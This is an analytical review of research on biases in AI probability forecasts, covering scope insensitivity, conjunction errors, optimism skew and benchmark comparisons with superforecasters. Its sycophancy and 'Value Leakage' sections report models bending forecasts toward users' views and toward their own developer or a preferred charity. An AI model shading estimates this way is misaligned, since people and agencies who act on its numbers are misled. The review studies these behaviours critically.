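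Phil Godzin, whose bot won the next quarter's tournament, addressed the problem by having a model group related questions and forecast each group together. Metaculus notes that in the previous quarter the bots' probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question often summed to more than 150%. Godzin suspected that grouping explained much of his success, but his bot also used more news sources and averaged several runs, so the result doesn't show how much grouping helped. Still, it fits the psychophysics study, where showing all the amounts at once made the ratings nearly proportional.

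*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared models with human experts on the risk of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But the experts' risk estimates rose steadily as the task that an AI system could perform became harder, while the models' estimates sometimes fell. The study suggests that the models may have responded to how relevant each task seemed to the attack. Comparing each forecast separately with an expert's would not reveal this error, because it lies in how the forecasts relate to each other.

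Deadlines are the simplest kind of scale to check. Suppose a disaster has a constant 5% chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the ten-year risk is about 40%. For a yearly risk r and a period of T years,

P(T) = 1 − (1 − r)^T.

In the other direction, a ten-year forecast of 8% implies a yearly risk of 1 − 0.92^(1/10), or about 0.8%.

Suppose a model gives an event a 5% chance of happening in the next year and, in a separate session, an 8% chance in the next ten. The forecasts are consistent, because the longer period has the higher probability. But they imply that if the first year passes safely, the total risk over the following nine is about 3%. That is about 0.36% a year, or a fourteenth of the first year's risk. Such a steep drop might be realistic for the collapse of a shaky ceasefire, but it would be very strange to expect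 one for earthquakes.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk explains only a little of such a gap. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a year, the average is still 5%, and the ten-year risk falls only from about 40% to about 35%, far above 8%.

Some developers already expect models to neglect scale. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt warning that scope insensitivity is common and suggesting that a forecast of 40% in 12 months might go with 10% in 3 months. If the risk were constant, the 3-month figure would be 12%, so dividing by four works fairly well here. It fails for more likely events. Under the same assumption, 90% in 12 months corresponds to 44% in 3 months, but dividing by four gives 22.5%.

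A prompt like this shows what its writers were worried about but doesn't measure how often models go wrong. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures how 30 models respond to time, but it uses choices instead of forecasts. Claude models picked the long-term option at most 3% of the time for every horizon under ten years, and 99% of the time at ten years. The study attributes this to a simple cutoff rule. If a model used such a rule for probabilities, its forecasts would stay flat from one year to nine and then jump, but choices and forecasts may not work the same way.

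The evidence of scope insensitivity in probability forecasts is moderate for thresholds, though it comes from bots that ran on models from 2024. The evidence for deadlines and death tolls is limited.

### Textbook problems

Base-rate neglect means judging a case by its details and ignoring how common such cases are. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 90 sick people and 990 healthy ones will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the disease. People often estimate a much higher chance, though they do better when they see the problem as counts of people instead of percentages.

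Current models do this well. Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios of this type, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, and gave them to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. The models' answers were so close to correct that Jhang dropped the planned formal tests, since there was almost no bias to reduce. How the problem was presented mattered more for weaker models. When Jhang put similar numbers into a prose story instead of a table, GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by 11 points on average. Qwen3-8B, which had done well with the tables, was off by 30. That comparison used only four stories, so the error sizes are rough.

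Even a perfect score on the textbook problem doesn't test the difficult part of forecasting, which is finding the right base rate. The problem supplies that rate, and the model only has to combine it with the test result. Someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold must first decide which past ceasefires are comparable, and the base rate might be 20% or 60% depending on that choice. A model that does the arithmetic correctly could still show availability bias by choosing comparison cases because they are famous.

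The conjunction error is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people read about Linda, a politically engaged woman, and many rate it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first cannot be more probable. The same mistake can occur with risk scenarios. "Hackers exploit a flaw in a supplier's software and shut down the power grid in January" may sound more convincing than "the power grid shuts down in January," but it must be less likely.

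Newer models make this error less often than people do. Jhang cites an experiment in which GPT-5 made it in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Five models in *OptimismBench* (2026) made it on 0 to 10% of items, although 28 to 33% of their answers moved the wrong way as evidence got stronger. In Jhang's own test, which used newly written characters and events, asking about the statements in separate prompts instead of together raised the estimate for the combined event by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to the single one.

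This is doubtful evidence, because the Linda problem has appeared in psychology textbooks for decades and its answer surely appears many times in models' training data. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev an original version of the problem and an edited one, 500 times each. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version incorrectly every time, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer. On 30 more scenarios that they wrote, Jev got 54% of the responses wrong. It was wrong every time on nine of the scenarios and never wrong on eleven others. In two scenarios, its accuracy switched between 0% and 100% depending on which option came first.

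Imperatrice and colleagues note that this does not prove Jev had memorized the original. Jev is also built for fast decisions, so a model that reasons at length might do much better. Still, the result makes a correct answer to the famous version nearly worthless as evidence. New problems like Jhang's are more informative, but they follow the same format, and recognizing that format is easier than noticing a conjunction that nobody has pointed out. Similarly, the Metaculus bots could probably have stated the rule that probabilities must sum to 100%, but they did not reliably apply it.

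There is little evidence that leading models neglect the base rate when a problem states it. There is moderate evidence of conjunction errors, with failure rates that vary greatly with the problem's wording.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Several results fit poorly with the idea that models trained on human writing inherit human biases, including some from the same studies that support it.

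When Marks and Vollberg had models rate gains and losses, eight of the nine post-trained models gave gains more weight than losses of the same size. People usually give losses at least as much weight. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as intensely as small losses. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models made choices, but they were still less averse to losses than people typically are. They weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, compared with a standard human figure of about 2.25.

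The 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested leaned toward change on average, whereas people tend to favor what they already have. Llama 3.2 1B was one of the least biased models but also one of the worst. It failed to choose an answer in a third of the cases, so its low scores on many biases probably reflect erratic answers more than good judgment.

Models sometimes make human errors because someone has asked them to imitate a human. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models answered surveys as if they were the participants, and versions of DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B made the Linda error. A wrong answer may be a successful imitation in that setting, so it doesn't show that the same model would make the mistake when asked for its best forecast.

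Hindsight bias is another exception. After people learn how something turned out, they tend to overstate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Jhang told models the outcome of an everyday situation, then asked them to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability than in their original forecasts, made without knowing it. The reason is unclear, but the models may have been overcorrecting for a bias described in their training data. Lowering their answers to correct for the human bias would have moved them even further from the original forecasts.

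## Do models lean toward good news or toward the user's view?

People who ask a model whether their plan will work usually hope it will, and they often say so. A model might overestimate success in general, or it might agree with what the user seems to believe. The evidence that models generally overestimate success is weaker than it first appears. There is better evidence that their forecasts shift toward the user's stated view, though some of that shift is reasonable.

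### Adding up success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama built *OptimismBench* to look for optimism without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, product launches, exercise routines, public policies and similar matters. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes the exam. In a separate prompt, it reads the same scenario and estimates the probability that the student does not pass. The two answers should add up to 100%, and Skew measures how far they depart from this:

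Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Suppose a model gives success an 80% chance and failure a 35% chance. The second answer implies a 65% chance of success, so Skew is 80 − 65, or +15. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

The example in their abstract shows why these labels are doubtful. A model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, so Skew is 70 − 85, or −15. They correctly write that the missing 15 points expose a distortion. But the formula classes the model as pessimistic, while most readers will probably think it optimistic because it rates success more than four times as likely as failure. In an appendix, they call GPT-5.4's answers pessimistic when it gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing.

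They tested 16 models from eight developers and asked each question five to ten times. Fourteen models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, Skew varied much more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages for the same model (1.5 points).

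The offset disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate. This is a useful check that the models understood the task, but they had to do little more than copy the number.

### Why a positive Skew isn't necessarily optimism

The formula is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. Swapping success and failure doesn't change the result, so Skew can't distinguish good news from bad.

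To see what it does measure, let t be the true probability of success, in percent. Let a be the amount by which the model overstates whichever outcome the question names, and let b be its lean toward good news. Then

P(success) = t + a + b

P(failure) = (100 − t) + a − b

Skew = 2a.

A lean toward good news cancels out in Skew. For example, a model that gave every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would be very optimistic but have a Skew of zero.

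The gap between the two answers, P(success) − P(failure), equals 2t − 100 + 2b, so it does contain the lean. It also contains the true probability, which nobody knows for these invented scenarios. But t is the same for every model, so differences between models' gaps still reveal which ones lean more toward success. Cho and Koshiyama report separate averages for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question:

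| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five models with a positive Skew rated failure as more likely than success. Sonnet 4.6, described as the pessimist of the group, leaned less toward failure than Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this problem by describing GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both probabilities rather than favoring success, but they still count it among the fourteen optimistic models.

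A model might overrate both outcomes because it tends to affirm whatever the question mentions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions in yes/no form significantly changes models' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that negated questions, such as those beginning "Is it not correct that", can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. But both studies concern yes/no questions, while *OptimismBench* requires numerical answers, so the same tendency may not explain its results.

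*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes another explanation, in which a model mixes the same default value into every estimate. Suppose the right answers are 70% for success and 30% for failure, and the model averages each with a default of 60%. It will answer 65% and 45%. Its Skew is +10, which counts as optimistic, although the model underrated success and overrated failure.

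### What post-training changes

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven open models before and after post-training. The two versions of each model share the same design and initial training, so this is a better test of post-training's effects than a comparison of different companies' products.

| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
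| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The Mistral result is very unreliable because only about 11% of that model's answers before post-training were in a usable format, compared with around 60% for the two larger Llama models.

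These large changes show that post-training can strongly affect whether a model's probabilities add up. They don't show that it reliably helps, since five of the eleven models ended up closer to zero and six further away. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of different rewards.

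Post-training may still make some models optimistic in the ordinary sense, but skew isn't the right measure for testing that. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) treats optimism as a known side effect of post-training in financial applications.

### One sentence of context

The estimates also moved a lot when Cho and Koshiyama added a single encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario. For a startup, the sentence might be that the founder has ten years of industry experience or has never run a startup. An encouraging sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference between the two was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

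A user can therefore move a forecast 20 points by choosing which true fact to mention. This isn't clearly a bias, since experience is relevant to whether a startup succeeds, and without data on outcomes, nobody can say whether the right difference is 5 points or 30.

Mistakes are easier to identify when the evidence gets stronger step by step, because the probability should then keep moving in one direction. Cho and Koshiyama report that answers moved the wrong way 27 to 47% of the time, with the highest rate for Gemini 3 Flash in Japanese. Even the English rate of about 30% is poor, since random answers would move the wrong way about half the time. A model can apparently respond strongly to the tone of the evidence but handle differences in its strength badly.

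### When the task is a recommendation

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would recommend an action and how strongly it would recommend the alternative. The same formula now gave negative scores for six of the seven models, from −13.2 to −69.6. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when recommending and that the direction of the bias depends on the task.

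The sign does change, but caution is only one possible explanation. Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 means that its two recommendations added up to about 30 out of 100, so it recommended neither option strongly. Unlike probabilities of success and failure, recommendations don't have to add up to 100, and a sensible adviser could be lukewarm about both options. In one scenario, for example, the options were to attempt an intermediate recipe for dinner guests or to stick to simpler recipes already mastered.

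Someone who tests a model's probability forecasts therefore learns little about the advice it will give. A model could overstate the chance that a project succeeds and still advise against starting it.

### Does a biased user make the model biased?

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's beliefs or wishes at the expense of good judgment. Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule it out as a cause of Skew by changing "a person" in the scenarios to "you" or "a close friend." This changed two models' results by less than 2 points, but the test is weak because the user still never says what they think will happen.

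Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested more directly how a biased user influences a model. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, decision scenarios for nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Each model received scenarios with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that displayed one of the nine biases. They then scored the size of the model's own bias, where 0 means none.

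Bias was higher after a biased message than after no message in six of the eight models. The increases were small, from 0.022 to 0.051 on starting scores of about 0.35 to 0.44, and the presence of any earlier message, even a neutral one, accounts for most of them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.35 with no earlier message, 0.40 after a biased one and 0.44 after a neutral one. Most of the other models were also less biased after a biased message than after a neutral one. Perhaps an obvious bias in the user's message prompts a model to avoid it.

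The models didn't shift toward the user's particular bias either. For instance, they anchored no more when the user displayed anchoring than when the user displayed a different bias. The planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a project will take, was an exception to the general pattern because biased messages increased it in all eight models, whichever bias the user displayed.

This study is sometimes relevant to forecasting, since a project timeline is a kind of forecast, but its models are now old and chose among fixed answers. It measures whether the model picks up a user's poor reasoning, which is different from whether it adopts the user's conclusion.

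### Believers and skeptics

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models adopt the user's conclusion. They used seven forecasts, such as the probability of a crewed Mars landing or of a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. They asked each question 100 times in each of three ways: with no personal remark, with a remark from a user in the field who expected success, and with a remark from a user in the field who doubted it.

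They measured each shift as a percentage of the furthest the forecast could have moved in that direction. A forecast of 40% can rise by at most 60 points, so a rise to 43% counts as 5%. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini shifted 1 to 7% toward believers but 22 to 34% toward skeptics on this measure. DeepSeek shifted 46 to 51% in either direction.

Three of these models appear to defer much more to bad news than to good, but some of that difference could come from the scale, which measures each shift as a share of the room available in that direction. From a starting forecast of 20%, a rise of 5 points uses only 6% of the room above, while a fall of 5 points uses 25% of the room below. Equal shifts from low starting forecasts would produce almost exactly the reported pattern.

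The results also overstate how often this happens, because Phan and colleagues chose the seven questions after screening for ones where forecasts moved both ways. The users claimed to work in the relevant field, so some deference was reasonable. But DeepSeek's shifts are hard to defend on those grounds, because a single sentence from a stranger moved its forecasts about halfway to certainty in whichever direction the stranger favored.

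### Separating deference from evidence

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use a better method to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They asked models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion attributed to a named third person, and then with the same opinion attributed to the user. If a model treats the opinion only as evidence, its answer shouldn't depend much on who holds it. The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behavior was culturally acceptable.

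The reported shifts are in log odds. Starting from 50%, GPT-4o-mini would move to 58% after the third person's opinion and to 60% after the user's. Claude Haiku 4.5 would move to about 52% and 54%. For both models, attributing the opinion to the user had a small but statistically significant extra effect. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B barely reacted to the third person's opinion, but the user's would move it to 76%.

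So the extra deference to the user was small in the two commercial models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly finds that models often shift toward a claim in the prompt whether or not the user seems to believe it. This is only partly reassuring, because a third person with no stated expertise may know nothing about the question either, and a model that shifts too readily toward anyone's claim will still give a poor forecast.

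Agreeing with the user can also reduce a model's error by accident. Atwell and colleagues measured error by comparing each answer with the one that followed from the model's own estimates of the starting probability and the strength of the evidence. Agreement with the user usually reduced this error when the model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, and generally increased it when the model had reacted too strongly.

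The clearest evidence that deferring to users makes models less accurate comes from questions with known answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that every model tested did worse on probability exercises when researchers added wrong suggestions from the user. No one can check a forecast about 2040 this way yet, but there is no obvious reason models would resist wrong suggestions better when the answer is unknown.

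### What the user wants, and what the model favors

A user can also want a particular answer without believing it. In an informal experiment, GPT-4o estimated the probability that researchers will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, before 2040. Telling it to reassure its audience raised the estimate by nearly 30%, whether the audience was a researcher or a policymaker. The experiment ran each of four prompts only eight times, and an instruction to reassure is close to a request for a higher number, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how large it is.

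Phan and colleagues tested a subtler influence, the user's financial interests. They asked models for the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years, with and without a remark that the user was considering an investment in an AI company. Such a user would like to hear a lower probability. But in an earlier screening test, every model also lowered its estimate for a user who stood to profit from a crash, so a lower estimate after the remark isn't enough to show that a model is telling investors what they want to hear.

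Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, originally designed this question to test whether a model's forecast changes with the company the user plans to invest in. In every version, the user hopes the bubble won't burst, so wanting to please the user can't easily explain a difference between companies. Claude models gave a lower probability of a crash when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was another firm. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models may have forecast the named company's prospects instead of the whole industry's. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favored Anthropic in a second test, where the company's name was only a tag on a post and the question covered any company.

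The largest effects came from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unaffected model's estimates would fall on the good cause's side about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

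Many forecasts are compared with a threshold. Suppose an aid agency tells a model that it will release emergency funds if the chance of famine is above 30%. A model with the same tendency might report 31% when its honest estimate was 27%, and the agency could not tell from the number alone.

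## How accurate are AI forecasts despite these biases?

On questions about the next few weeks or months, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate on average as the best human forecasters. Most of these systems search for news, run one or more language models several times and combine the answers. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But average accuracy in forecasting tournaments is weak evidence of accuracy on rare, distant or politically charged risks, where a bias could do the most harm.

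### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. The Institute's president, psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave the name "superforecasters" to people whose tournament forecasts have been unusually accurate.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. An example is whether a share price will be higher in a month. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates.

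ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The best AI systems forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, but both are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose models. On this index, perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, scores 50. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

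In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

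### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, published *Not So Fast* later that month. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the Institute has compared every new AI system with those predictions. They also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomized trials have found that teams beat individuals. The Institute uses the median of their forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but not the benefit of discussion.

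The people and the current AI systems also answered different questions. The Institute adjusts for this, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It also says the results may change as more questions resolve, and are more consistent with AI systems matching people than with AI systems outperforming them.

Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that in April, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, a point behind Cassi, though their forecasts had not changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, attributes the drop to harder questions entering the pool, which lowered the whole scale.

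The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in October that the Institute was gathering more human forecasts. It doesn't seem to have published results by early December, so its claim of parity still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids this problem in FutureEval, the current name of the tournament series whose 2024 bots gave incoherent answers about cryptocurrency prices. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. It picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy:

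| Season | Top-ten bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and an average of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

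If the bot and professional teams were equally good, there would be a 93.5% chance of a gap at least as large as this summer's (p = 0.935). Either team could still have a modest advantage. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

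The professionals look stronger individually. They took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. The team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts, so hundreds of weaker bots can pull it away from the good bots' forecasts. Only a few well-built systems match professionals, so someone who asks an arbitrary bot shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

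Bots also do well in open competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

### Copying the market price

Each market question in ForecastBench includes the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

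Dominus shows that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions when the prompt left out the market price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price in the prompt, they scored 68.1. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to it made the forecast worse.

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters will look skilled by luck. The test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters had been given. The price on the due date was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so a forecaster that failed to beat it may still have added something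 to the older price. About a quarter of the systems on the public leaderboard scored better than the baseline of copying the older price, though some of them may have been lucky.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to these two, because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard.

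Copying market prices can't fully explain how Cassi caught up with the superforecasters, who saw the prices too. But a high score on market questions may still reflect the market price more than the forecaster's skill. *ForecastGym* (2026) gave four models a fixed set of evidence collected before the outcomes were known, and none beat the market. Even combining the models' forecasts with the market price, and giving the price more weight, did worse than using the price alone.

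### Tests that leak the answer

Many earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters were based on tests on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such tests.

In a backtest, where a model is tested on questions that have already been resolved, the choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by 2025. A model that knows it is taking a backtest can deduce this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial to answer for this kind of reason.

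Search engines also leak information about later events. Researchers usually limit a model's searches to pages dated before the event being forecast, but websites often update a page without changing its date. One search restricted to January through September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search rankings can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became world famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

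*ForecastGym* reports that Gemini achieved a Brier score of 0.080 using search results that the provider Exa had filtered by date. This was far better than any model, or even the market, achieved with evidence collected live.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) models the effect as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY.

When a backtest leaks the outcome to a model, the model's forecast P can be modeled as P = (1 − w)H + wY, where H is the forecast it would make without the leak, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the strength of the leak. Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)². A leak with w = 0.3 cuts the Brier score roughly in half, so a system that would score 0.20 without the leak scores 0.098 with it. Any consistent bias in H shrinks too, so a leaky backtest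 can make a biased model look unbiased.

Besides leakage, an unequal comparison with humans is another reason to distrust these results. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* discusses a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). However, the researchers had applied a mathematical adjustment to the model's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The FutureEval and ForecastBench results are more credible because their forecasters had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

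### What a good average can hide

Suppose that 10 of the 500 questions in a round concern disasters, each with a true probability of 2%, and that a system gives each one 10%. Its expected squared error on each of these questions rises by (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, which raises its average over all 500 questions by about 0.00013. If its Brier score would otherwise have been 0.1000, its index falls from 68.38 to 68.36. Overstating the probability of every disaster fivefold therefore lowers the index by only 0.02 points, a fifth of the tiny gap that Harford reported between superforecasters and the best AI.

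Understating a risk can add even less to a forecast's error. Forecasting 1% when the true risk is 5% adds only 0.0016 to the expected squared error on that question, though it could leave a government badly unprepared.

No one can score a forecast about a distant risk until the outcome is known. All the questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved by May 2026, so the results don't measure how well the same bots forecast events in 2040.

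There is direct evidence that accuracy on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had about 30 models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as infections in an epidemic. The models gave central estimates and ranges, including a high value that they gave the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding.

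Stronger models were more accurate than weaker ones at short range but less accurate at long range. For measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was 0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The stronger models detected the accelerating growth but extended it too far, so the high values in their forecasts were often much too high once an outbreak had peaked. When Merrill and colleagues replaced accelerating growth with steady growth followed by the same kind of crash, stronger models were again more accurate.

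Scores on yes/no questions may not reflect this failure. Suppose two models forecast the size of an outbreak that ends with 1,000 cases. One model's high value is 5,000 and the other's is 5 million, but if both give a 95% chance of more than 500 cases, they receive the same Brier score on that question. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts of a simulated strategy game, stronger models did better on yes/no questions but worse on the full range.

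Among the worst errors were Claude Opus 4.6's forecasts of Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, where its central estimates were about seven million times too high. The model wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its forecasts still followed the trend. Most of these tests used numbers without context and little or no reasoning, so a full forecasting system might do better. Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts for Covid-19 but not for hyperinflation.

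Politically charged risks provide few outcomes for testing forecasts, and those outcomes often depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who guesses the winner of the next US presidential election and bases every forecast about 2025 on that guess. Half the time, the forecaster will look highly accurate because one lucky guess made dozens of forecasts correct. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts of political events from three AI companies with those of the Metaculus community and academic experts. The expert forecasts cover only six events, far too few to show whether anyone's probabilities are skewed toward one party.

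Markets can have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarizes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on market prices will tend to inherit such errors.

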